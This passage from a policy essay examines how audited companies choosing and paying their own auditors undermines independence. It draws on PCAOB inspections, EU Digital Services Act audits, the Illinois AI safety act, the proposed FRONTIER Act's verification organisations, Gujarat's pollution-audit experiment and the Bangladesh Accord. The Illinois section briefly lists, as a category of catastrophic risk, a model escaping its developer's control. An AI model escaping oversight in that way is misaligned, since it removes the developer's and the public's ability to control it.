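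EY attributes its 2025 result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, is doubtful. In a 2026 CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?*, he calculates that the Big Four's combined rate would have been 14% to 17% instead of 8% if the earlier trend had continued. He puts the odds of a fall that large by chance at about 1 in 14,000.

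Kramer suspects that the PCAOB or the SEC removed findings after firms complained. Firms have 30 days to challenge a draft of their report, and the law keeps the exchange secret. The PCAOB dated two of the four reports 21 May 2026, the PwC report 12 June and the EY report 22 July. A year earlier, all four firms' reports had the same date. The PCAOB's chair, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at EY, and Kramer says they should confirm that they took no part in any decision about EY.

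He admits that this is speculation. His calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show whether audits improved, inspectors became more lenient or inspectors chose different audits to review. Every firm in the table had also improved between 2023 and 2024, before the change of leadership. Outside the United States, the trend has gone the other way. A survey of audit regulators described in Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* found that the share of inspected audits with at least one finding had risen since 2022.

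There is less doubt that the PCAOB has become politically weaker. The House of Representatives voted in 2025 to abolish it in a large budget bill, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members. Canadian Accountant reports cuts of 9% to the board's budget and about 5% to its staff. In 2026 the board proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms employ an outside expert to judge their quality controls (Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). It also planned to close the office that represented investors, according to *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026).

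The law gives the board little protection. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down a provision that had made its members hard to dismiss, so the SEC can now remove them at will. The levy prevents any company from punishing the PCAOB for a harsh inspection, but it can't protect the board from the officials who approve its budget. Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit to oversee the auditors of AI developers, with government approving its standards. To avoid the same weakness, it would need fixed terms for its members and a budget that officials could not easily cut.

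### The EU's audits of online platforms

The closest precedent in technology is Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. These companies must pay for an independent audit at least once a year and publish the report. The auditor checks whether they follow the Act's rules, such as those on illegal content, advertising and the protection of children.

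The independence rules, reprinted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, closely resemble those in finance. An auditor may not accept a contingent fee or audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. It may not sell the company other services related to the audited matters in the year before or after the audit, but it may sell unrelated ones. The European Commission's *Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) also bars the platform from influencing the auditor's methods and requires their contract to appear with the report.

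Under the same regulation, the platform chooses the auditor and checks that it is independent. The Act sets no cap on one client's share of the auditor's income and created no equivalent of the PCAOB to inspect auditors. The platform also supplies the benchmarks on which the auditor bases its criteria. A platform with low benchmarks can therefore do well in an audit that follows every rule, unless the auditor challenges those benchmarks.

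Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 DSA audits, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (Albert, 2025). EY audits Google's services, and Deloitte audited the travel site Booking.com in the first round. The consulting firm FTI audited the social network X in that round and has since audited the pornography site Pornhub.

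The auditors that online platforms hire appear very strict, judging by their audit results. The Compact article *From regulation to reality*, written by KPMG staff, says 18 of 19 platforms received negative reports in 2024, although a later KPMG chart implies the number was 16. In the second round of audits, 19 of 23 platforms received a negative opinion, and only the adult site Stripchat received a fully positive one.

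The overall opinion is misleading, though, because a single failed obligation makes it negative. Google reports that EY found its five audited services compliant with 331 of 352 obligations (94%), or about 70 obligations per service. If a service had an independent 94% chance of meeting each obligation, its chance of meeting all 70 would be about 1.3% (0.94^70). In practice failures tend to cluster, which raises that chance, but almost any large platform will still fail at least one obligation.

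Opinions on individual obligations are more informative. *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), by KPMG, itself one of the auditors, found that 11% of these opinions were negative in the first round and 6% in the second. The most frequent failure was in the notices that platforms must send to people who report illegal content. In the second round, 43% of opinions on this duty were negative. Late or incomplete notices are easy to prove, and auditors evidently do report such failures by clients who pay them.

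Auditors were far more lenient on the Act's broadest duties, which require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as threats to elections or public health. Albert, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, read all 19 first-round reports and found that auditors mostly checked whether the platform had documented a process, and seldom whether it had judged the risks correctly. Only X received any negative conclusions on these duties.

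### What happened when an auditor was strict

FTI criticised X for failing to analyse how its recommendations to users, advertising and content moderation affected systemic risks. X declined to carry out FTI's proposals, arguing that the European Commission was already investigating it on the same points and might reach a different view. For the second round, X replaced FTI with the accounting firm BDO, which followed guidance from its industry group that auditors should in many cases give no conclusion on matters under Commission investigation. KPMG's tally shows no negative conclusion on any individual obligation for X in that round.

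X may have had other reasons for changing auditors, but the incentive inequality predicts this sequence. A Commission investigation raises the chance that someone will expose a lenient opinion, which should encourage honesty. Many auditors responded by giving no opinion, an option the inequality leaves out. This protected them from being proved wrong without upsetting the client. The industry group's stated reason is that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor hasn't seen. That is a fair point, but an auditor could say so and still report what its own evidence shows, as FTI did.

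Few companies have replaced their auditor so far. Of the 19 with two rounds of reports by late 2025, only X and the Chinese marketplace AliExpress had done so. Wikipedia kept its auditor and went from no negative opinions in the first round to the highest proportion of any platform in the second, although KPMG's method of counting may exaggerate the change. FTI has also stayed strict with Pornhub. Scott and Jahangir (2026) report in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that in the third round FTI found the site non-compliant on protecting children for the second year running and rejected its arguments against checking every visitor's age.

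Poor methods may be as serious a problem as client pressure. In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found that auditors tested the same legal duty in very different ways, often with little technical depth. The auditors used techniques from financial auditing, mostly inspecting documents, interviewing staff and confirming that a control worked on the day of the test. A platform's recommendations change constantly and differ from user to user, so a check like this can miss a great deal.

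The platform's explanations can also be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite a study in which TikTok told users it was showing them a video because they had commented on similar ones. It gave this reason for 34% of the videos shown to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who checked only that an explanation appeared would have passed the platform. The researchers propose that auditors create simulated users, such as a 15-year-old with particular interests, and record what the platform shows them. This would help even an auditor with no independence problem, and it would make a lenient conclusion harder to defend because others could repeat the test.

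OpenAI, a frontier AI developer, will soon have to undergo these audits. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*), and the additional duties apply from the end of December (Telecompaper, *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*). Under the Commission's timetable, an auditor that OpenAI chooses and pays will have to complete its first report by about the end of 2027.

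## AI laws that let the developer choose its auditor

In July 2026, Illinois enacted the first US state law to require safety audits of AI developers. Much as in the EU's platform audits, the company hires an auditor, pays the fee and publishes the result. A bill in Congress would go further by requiring the largest developers to use a verifier licensed by the government, but the developers would still hire it.

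### The Illinois act

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of "large frontier developers", companies that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. From January 2028, each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

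From the same date, each large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor needs relevant expertise but no licence. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The Act has few other rules on independence. It doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor could also sell the developer consulting. It doesn't require developers to change auditors periodically, make auditors wait before taking a job with a client, or assign a regulator to inspect auditors' work. Even with the ban on contingent fees, the auditor still depends on the developer for next year's contract.

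The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and public disclosures, describes any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. A developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. An auditor who reports a deviation therefore gives the state evidence against its own client. A developer also has a reason to keep its framework vague, because a specific promise is easier to break. The penalties are small for companies this large. A developer just above the revenue threshold would pay at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for skipping its first audit.

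The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, and it must describe and justify the cuts as far as those concerns allow. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency also get only the redacted copy, even if they ask for the report. The Act has no procedure for contesting a redaction, so an official who suspects a company of hiding an embarrassing finding would probably have to go to court.

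The Act requires each large developer to pay the state agency a proportionate share of the cost of administering the law, but this pooled fee does not cover auditors. Illinois could have paid auditors from the same fund and chosen them itself.

Most of the Illinois Act follows laws in California and New York, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). DLA Piper (2026) describes the audit as the prominent difference between the three otherwise similar laws. New York considered a similar audit duty and dropped it. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* reports that New York still requires a single audit once a developer becomes large enough. This is probably a mistake, because the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) finds no equivalent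 of the Illinois audit in either state. The audit was also contested in Illinois, where TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, pushed back against it.

### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), or H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. In early September, LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), still listed it as pending in committee. Later that month, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that no AI bill had reached the House floor. If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

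The bill would require a large developer to hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own framework, under rules that repeat much of the Illinois wording. A very large developer would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that would judge whether the developer's framework and safety practices were good enough. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the IVOs and set minimum requirements for frameworks, which should make it harder for a developer to pass an audit by promising very little.

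The developer chooses and pays in all three columns of the table.

| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act compliance audit | FRONTIER Act IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which frontier developers | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years |
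| How often | Yearly | Yearly | At least every six months |
| Question | Did the developer follow the Act's rules and its own framework? | Did the developer follow its own framework? | Are the framework and safety practices adequate? |
| Who gets the full report | The developer | The developer, which must send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy | The Under Secretary and the developer, at the same time |
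| Who can contest redactions | The Act has no procedure | The bill has no procedure, but the Under Secretary may write one | Federal officials and participating state attorneys general |
| Specific penalty for a lenient auditor | None | None | Loss of licence |

Sending the IVO's report to the government and the developer at the same time would prevent the developer from burying an unwelcome report or negotiating over it after delivery. But the bill doesn't stop an IVO from showing the developer a draft, and most of the bargaining could happen then. After delivery, the developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about the IVO's recommendations, and the IVO then has seven days to give its opinion of that plan. The developer publishes a redacted version within 30 days of receiving the report. Officials who think a redaction goes too far can ask the Under Secretary to review it, and the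 Under Secretary may read the full text before deciding. Journalists and other members of the public have no right to request a review, and the bill exempts the reports from freedom-of-information requests.

An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model. The government's powers over lesser problems are less clear. A developer must respond to the IVO's recommendations, but the bill does not expressly require the developer to carry them out. The Under Secretary's rules might add that requirement.

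The IVO applies a very broad standard. Protection against catastrophic risk is "acceptable" if it is enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh that risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is expected to bring $200 billion of benefits and that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If the chance of a catastrophe is 5%, the expected cost is $50 billion and the model passes. At 25%, the expected cost is $250 billion and it fails. Nobody can currently measure such a probability well enough to prove that an IVO's estimate was too low. Open questions like this leave the most room for leniency, as the EU's audits of systemic risks showed.

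The bill's independence rules for IVOs are ambitious but unfinished. The Under Secretary may license only applicants that have shown their "independence from the artificial intelligence industry", and must write conflict-of-interest rules that require IVOs to report where their money comes from. A business that earns all its fees from AI developers hardly seems independent of the AI industry, and the bill doesn't explain how it could be. The bill expressly bans contingent fees for the yearly auditor but not for IVOs, leaving their conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary's rules. Those rules would probably ban contingent fees too, but Congress could add a one-sentence ban to the bill.

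Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, would also study the IVO market every year. It would report how many IVOs there were, whether they could meet demand, what kept new ones out and what threatened their independence. The study could show lawmakers that the system was failing, but only Congress or the Under Secretary could fix it.

Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, who supports the bill, points out a gap in its coverage. A developer has to exceed both the revenue and the spending threshold, so a research company with no sales could spend well over $10 billion and never need an IVO or a yearly audit. King also criticises the rule that the Under Secretary may raise the 10^26 computing threshold but not lower it, because better algorithms could produce equally dangerous models with less computing.

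The bill would also stop states from imposing their own audit duties for catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the Illinois, California and New York laws as examples of what this clause targets. Congress could therefore override the Illinois audit requirement before the first audit takes place. The largest developers would instead face a much more thorough check, while smaller ones would face roughly the audit Illinois already requires.

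### State experiments with voluntary verification

Some states have considered IVOs that developers could use voluntarily. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, describes three of these efforts:

- Connecticut's AI law, enacted in spring 2026, creates a pilot lasting several years. The state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs, and their certification would help a company defend itself in court without fully protecting it.
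- California's SB 813 would have shielded developers from lawsuits over harm if they met standards set by a private body that the state attorney general had accredited. The bill failed in this year's session.
- Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

A voluntary scheme has to reward developers for taking part, and the reward makes the conflict of interest worse. A company facing billions of dollars in possible damages would pay a great deal for a certificate that blocked the lawsuits, and it would have a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. A full shield from lawsuits would also remove one of the main ways outsiders learn that a certifier did poor work, because injured people could no longer sue and demand the company's documents. Connecticut's weaker reward is safer in both respects, though fewer developers may want it.

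### The case for competing verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, developed the idea behind these proposals, which she calls "regulatory markets". In April 2023 Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a version for AI. The government would set the level of safety, private regulators would compete to find the best way to achieve it, and each developer would have to hire one of them. The government would license the private regulators and hold them to account for the results. Dean Ball, a policy writer, compares the arrangement to bank supervision. He proposed a voluntary version in which certified developers would gain protection from some lawsuits over misuse by their customers. Fathom, a non-profit, turned Ball's version into model legislation.

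Supporters argue that legislators and agencies understand frontier models less well than the companies building them, and that any technical rule written into law will soon be out of date. Under the FRONTIER Act, each IVO would propose its own tests and methods in its licence application and keep them up to date. King expects such a market to attract former engineers from the AI companies, insurance veterans and experts from government safety institutes, many of whom a government agency would struggle to hire. These are good reasons to use private experts, but they don't explain why the developer should choose among them.

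King's answer is that IVOs would build reputations, and no developer would want one known for being slow or incompetent, or one that charged more. But this list leaves out strictness, and a developer might well want a fast, competent and cheap IVO that gave it the benefit of the doubt. More competition among IVOs could make this worse, as it does among rating agencies in Bolton and colleagues' model of credit ratings.

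In a statement welcoming the bill, Fathom argues that verifiers would be accountable because the government could revoke their licences if their work did not hold up in practice. Fathom helped to develop the IVO model, so it wants the idea to succeed, but it accepts no corporate donations and has no obvious financial stake. Its newsletter post *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* adds that the developer, the tester and the standard-setter would be three separate bodies. That is an improvement on a developer testing its own work, but the developer would still hire the tester.

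*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, the group's op-ed in the Washington Examiner, compares verification to a crash test. The comparison weakens the case for letting developers choose their auditors, because the best-known American crash-test ratings come from a government agency and an institute funded by insurers, and carmakers hire neither.

### Whether the threat of losing a licence is enough

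LawAI objects that developers would select and pay the organisations that certify them, which gives an IVO a financial reason to be lenient. It would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, so that insurers would assess the risk with their own money at stake. However, King quotes a LawAI researcher, Charlie Bullock, calling the FRONTIER Act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced". Germer (2026) similarly argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that the bill is a meaningful step but still lacks truly independent verification.

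The bill's main defence against this problem is the IVO's licence. The Under Secretary would have to revoke it if models that the IVO had verified turned out to lack acceptable protection against catastrophic risk. An IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out. The risk of losing its licence therefore gives an IVO a reason to report weaknesses in writing, even when it wants to keep the developer as a client.

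The incentive inequality shows how strong that push would be. An IVO gains by shading a report when the fees that honesty puts at risk (p × V) exceed the expected loss from being caught (q × L). Suppose an IVO has m clients of equal value and would lose all of them along with its licence. L is then m × V, and shading pays when

p × V > q × m × V, which simplifies to q < p / m

The value of the fees cancels out, so the minimum chance of being caught that makes honesty the better choice depends only on p and the number of clients. If p is 30%, an IVO with 100 clients does better by being honest as long as its chance of being caught is above 0.3%. With two clients the chance has to be above 15%, and with one client above 30%.

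The bill counts affiliates' revenue, so the largest technology companies would easily meet its revenue threshold, but its spending threshold probably leaves fewer than ten developers that would need an IVO. If several IVOs competed, each would therefore have only one or two large clients, and the threat of revocation works worst when an IVO has so few.

The bill's immunity clause weakens the deterrent further. A licensed IVO could not be sued over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by its wilful misconduct, which victims would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. A company that lost $5 billion in a cyberattack could recover nothing from the IVO. If an IVO had two clients worth $50 million each, losing its licence would cost it $100 million. If it also had to pay $900 million in damages, L would be $1 billion,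 and a 1.5% chance of being caught would be enough to keep it honest, compared with 15% under immunity. There is a reasonable argument for some protection, since few organisations would take the work if one mistake could bankrupt them, and a small non-profit could not pay $900 million. But Congress could cap damages instead of abolishing nearly all of them.

Much therefore depends on the chance of being caught. The bill lets the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. These assessments could serve as back-checks, in which a second, independent party repeats part of an audit, if the Under Secretary always assigned them to a different IVO. The bill doesn't require a different IVO or set a minimum number of repeats. The Under Secretary would also need staff who could recognise a weak assessment. An earlier draft of the legislation authorised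 $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's own testing body, but the FRONTIER Act leaves this funding out. King supports private verification but still wants Congress to invest heavily in the centre.

Even an Under Secretary who realised that an IVO was lenient might hesitate to revoke its licence. With only a few IVOs in the market, losing one could leave a developer with nobody to assess it for months. Revoking the licence would also mean admitting a mistake, because the Under Secretary approved the IVO's methods as adequate when granting it. The bill helps by making revocation compulsory once the Under Secretary has found a failure, but the Under Secretary still decides whether to make that finding.

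Revocation therefore only partly answers LawAI's objection. It would deter an IVO from ignoring a glaring defect that another expert could easily confirm, but it would do much less to deter a long series of generous judgements on hard questions. The bill also doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict IVO after an adverse report, as X did with its auditor under the EU's rules. The Under Secretary's rules could easily fix this by requiring official approval before a developer dismisses its IVO.

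### Safeguards for a market with very few clients

Safeguards from finance are hard to apply in such a small market. An IVO funded only by assessment fees would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay below the EU's 15% threshold for fees from one client. If fewer than ten developers needed an IVO, only one IVO could have seven of them, leaving no competition. An IVO could also stay below the threshold by earning money from other work, but this favours large consulting and accounting firms over the specialist evaluators who know most about frontier models. Rotation is difficult too, because a developer that has to change IVOs needs others with the right expertise and spare capacity.

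The proposal by Brundage and colleagues in January 2026 deals better with what auditors should examine than with who should hire them. It calls for deep, secure access to non-public information and for audits that cover the whole organisation, including its information security, its safety decisions and its use of unreleased models. The FRONTIER Act's IVO assessment comes close to this. The Illinois audit is narrower, and a developer there may restrict note-taking and copying, which could make a thorough audit slow. Voluntary standards could help set the terms of the work. AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, access and transparency. If every capable evaluator insisted on these conditions, a developer could not get weaker ones by hiring a different evaluator, but a single evaluator willing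 to accept less would undermine this.

Brundage has since suggested pooled industry funding and a rule that "auditees can pay but not select", according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). He was most confident that an explicit policy would be better than drifting into dependence on the audited companies' money, as he thinks financial auditing did. Fortune reported that his institute, AVERI, has received money from Fathom, though his rule would stop developers from choosing their auditor, which the bill Fathom favours lets them do.

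The FRONTIER Act would need only a small change to adopt that rule. The Under Secretary would already have a list of licensed IVOs and could assign one to each very large developer, which would still pay for the audit. The developer could then no longer respond to an honest report by denying the IVO its next contract, and p would fall close to zero unless the developer could influence the assignments. But an IVO would then depend on the Under Secretary for all its work, and might hesitate to report that a model was dangerous if the administration wanted it released.

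## Pooled fees and assigned auditors

Few regulators have stopped companies from choosing their own auditors. The best test of this so far is an experiment that Duflo and colleagues ran with Gujarat's pollution regulator in 2009 and 2010. It covered 473 highly polluting plants, mostly textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat.

Gujarat already required plants to change auditors after three years. The regulator also recertified audit teams every two years, limited each team to 15 plants a year and could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. False readings were common despite these fairly strict rules.

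### How the experiment worked

The researchers picked 233 of the plants at random for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. Each plant in the reformed group had to accept an auditor the researchers assigned by lottery. The auditor earned a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), which covered the measurements and left a small profit. The going rate was about 24,000 rupees. The money came from a central pool the researchers had raised for the study, so the experiment did not test whether plants would accept a levy.

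Engineering colleges then back-checked the auditors by repeating 20% of the audit visits without warning, typically about ten days later. They measured the same pollutants at the same points in the plant. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check but not which visits the colleges would repeat. By law the colleges audited a different class of plants, so they did not compete with the auditors they checked.

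In the second year the researchers also paid for accuracy. For each pollutant they calculated

d = (auditor's reading − back-check reading) / standard deviation of back-check readings

where the standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. They averaged d over six water pollutants and separately over three air pollutants, and the mean of those two averages was the auditor's score. A score of zero meant that the auditor and the college agreed on average. A negative score meant that the auditor had reported too little pollution.

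| Auditor's rank for accuracy | Pay per audit (rupees) |
|---|---|
| Most accurate half | 52,500 |
| Next quarter | 40,000 |
| Least accurate quarter | 35,000 |

Average pay stayed at 45,000 rupees. The formula had weaknesses. An auditor could offset an understated reading for one pollutant with an overstated reading for another. Because the bands depended on rank, half the auditors would have earned the top rate even if all of them had understated pollution equally, though such coordination was unlikely with more than 20 audit firms in the scheme.

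### What the auditors and plants did

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors did not know that anyone might check. "Just below" in the table means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| All pollutants: readings falsely reported as legal | 29% | about 5% |
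| Dust from boilers: auditors' readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Dust from boilers: back-check readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Many auditors under the old system seem to have simply written down a dust reading slightly under the limit. They reported 7% of these plants as over the limit, but the colleges found that 59% were. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but did not end them. Auditors in the reformed group still reported far more readings just below the limit than the colleges found.

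Some firms worked under both systems at once: nine of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at a plant in the reformed group than at a plant in the other group. This suggests that auditors changed their behaviour, and that the reports didn't improve only because honest auditors volunteered for the reformed system while dishonest ones stayed away. It also makes it unlikely that auditors improved just because they were better off or knew that researchers were watching them, since either would have affected a firm's work at all its plants. The evidence is less precise when the comparison also uses the back-checks. The difference within firms is then in the same direction, but chance could explain it (p = 0.12).

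Plants responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, pollution in the reformed group was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average (95% confidence interval roughly 0.02 to 0.41). For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, this difference is about 43 milligrams per litre, and the legal limit is 30. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, but the share of readings within the limit hardly rose.

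The way the regulator enforced pollution limits explains this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was over ten times the limit. Honest audits were therefore a threat only to the worst polluters. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report to the study's funder, also describes a parallel trial that doubled state inspections from the usual two a year to four. In a preliminary analysis, the extra inspections did not significantly reduce pollution.

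### Which part of the package mattered

The experiment introduced assignment, flat fees and back-checks together, and its sample was too small to test each one separately. It shows that the package worked, but not whether part of it would work alone. Two comparisons, neither of them randomised, hint at the effects of individual parts. When accuracy pay began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, interrupting a steady decline. Under the old system, auditors became more accurate after a surprise back-check at one of their plants.

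The incentive inequality (shading is profitable when p × V > q × L) suggests why the scheme's parts depend on each other. Assigning auditors brought p (the added chance of losing the client after an honest report) close to zero, because a plant could neither dismiss its auditor nor choose to rehire it. Back-checks raised q, the chance of being caught. If an auditor shaded its findings on all three yearly visits to one plant, the chance that a college would repeat at least one of those visits was 1 − 0.8^3, or 49%. For five plants, the chance was 1 − 0.8^15, or 96%.

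A plant could still offer a bribe, and an auditor would profit from shading the results if the bribe exceeded q × L. Accuracy pay raised L, the loss from being caught. An auditor with ten assigned plants would have lost 175,000 rupees by falling from the top pay band to the bottom one. Without back-checks, an auditor could have collected the higher fee, skipped the measurements and taken bribes. If plants had still chosen their own auditors, a reputation for leniency would have brought in work.

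The blogger gulzar05 (2015) called the old system a straw man and doubted that anyone needed a long, expensive trial to show that independent auditors do better than auditors hired by the polluter. The direction of the result may have been predictable, but its size was not. The supposed straw man was the law in Gujarat, and most audit markets work the same way. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

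### What India adopted

Gujarat's regulator approved the reform in 2012 but had to wait for the state's High Court, which had created the audit scheme in the 1990s after farmers sued over pollution in an irrigation canal. J-PAL, the research network behind the trial, announced in *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* that new guidelines required random assignment of auditors and double-checking of their work. Since March 2015, software has assigned the auditors so that officials have no say in who audits a given plant, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Plants pay a fixed price for audits.

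Gujarat did not go on to adopt the back-checks. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which helped to fund the trial, found that officials were still reading through audit reports themselves instead of sending experts to repeat the measurements. Gujarat had therefore lowered p but done little about q. The officials did not explain why they weren't sending experts, but 3ie suspected a shortage of money and staff, or resistance from existing auditors.

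There are signs that this was not enough. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 review of air pollution control in Gujarat, examined audit reports on 26 large plants from 2017 to 2019. Some readings did not match those from the regulator's own inspections or from automatic monitors. Only six reports estimated a plant's total emissions, and five of those estimates were wrong. The regulator had not raised the missing data with the auditors, and the public could not see the reports. These findings don't prove dishonesty, because readings can differ for innocent reasons and the review did not compare the reports with earlier ones. But nobody has shown that the gains from the experiment lasted after the back-checks ended.

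Other states showed interest without following through. An order by the Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) came closer to a true pooled fee than Gujarat's experiment had. Plants would pay the board a set amount, 25,000 rupees a year for larger plants, and the board would choose auditors at random and pay them. According to 3ie, Odisha never implemented the order.

India's national Environment Audit Rules, which the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued in August, require random assignment of auditors to projects. They also bar auditors from having a financial interest in a project or auditing their own earlier work. But under another clause, an auditor's duties include audits "upon assignment by the project proponent", meaning the project's owner. The rules do not explain how an owner can assign an audit if auditors are assigned at random.

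The rules also leave the size of the fee, and how it is paid, to later guidelines. The ministry could create a pool or let each company pay its auditor directly. Direct payment would do less harm under a lottery than under client-pays, but a company that can delay or dispute an invoice still has some influence over the auditor. The rules do not require back-checks. If an official's report contradicts the auditor's, the official's version normally prevails, if a senior officer approves and the government records its reasons. *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a critique by two law students published by Law and Other Things, objects to this precedence and to the lack of any duty to publish audit reports.

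The scheme has been slow to start. In March 2026 the ministry put the National Productivity Council, a body under the commerce ministry, in charge of certifying and registering auditors. Afterwards, the council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency* page still listed the application forms as coming soon. In its *Corrigendum*, the council asked people to disregard draft guidelines that had gone online by mistake.

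Whoever runs a fee pool can also have a conflict of interest. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) reports that several state pollution boards get most of their revenue from issuing permits to the plants they regulate. Such a board may not want an assigned auditor to find reasons to close plants that pay it for permits.

### The Bangladesh Accord

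The Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed in April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Commercial auditors had checked working conditions in at least two of the factories inside, but inspecting the building's structure was not part of their job. Within weeks, clothing brands and two global union federations signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which created a shared inspectorate. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and the Accord covered about 1,600 factories.

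The brands paid for the inspections through a levy proportional to the volume of clothing each bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year, with a sliding scale of minimum payments for smaller buyers. A steering committee appointed the chief inspector and set the budget. It had equal numbers of union and company representatives and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. The inspector could not also work for a brand, a union or a factory. A factory therefore had no say in who inspected it, and a brand that wanted to keep a cheap supplier open could not dismiss the inspector.

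The inspectors had to publish each report within six weeks, along with the factory's repair plan if there was one. Brands had to make sure their suppliers could afford the repairs, and stop buying from factories that refused to make them. A union that thought a brand was breaking the agreement could take the dispute to the steering committee and then to binding arbitration, which national courts could enforce. The unions brought two such cases in 2016. Both ended in settlements, and in one a brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs at its suppliers.

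According to the Accord's own figures, factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards found in the first inspections by mid-2018, and more than 90% by 2020. Many repairs were late, and in 2018 most factories still had some work outstanding. This is still an unusually good record for private inspections. Most audit schemes end with a report, but the Accord's inspectors returned to check whether factories had made the repairs, such as installing fire doors.

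The effect of giving unions half the votes is harder to judge. A rival scheme led by North American retailers, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, also used pooled fees and published its findings, but no union signed it and unions had no equal share of control. It reported that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs by the end of 2018. Both figures come from the schemes themselves and cover different factories, so they don't show which scheme was stricter. The features the schemes shared, a common fund and customers who would stop buying, may explain most of the repairs. Union control probably mattered more when a brand broke its promises, because the unions could then take the brand to arbitration.

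Companies can gain some control over the pool that pays their inspectors, as happened with the Accord. Factory owners and the Bangladeshi government objected to a foreign-run inspectorate, and after a long court fight a new body, the RMG Sustainability Council, took over the inspections in 2020. Factory owners hold a third of the seats on its board, alongside brands and unions, which gives them a vote over the inspectors.

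### The plan to assign credit raters

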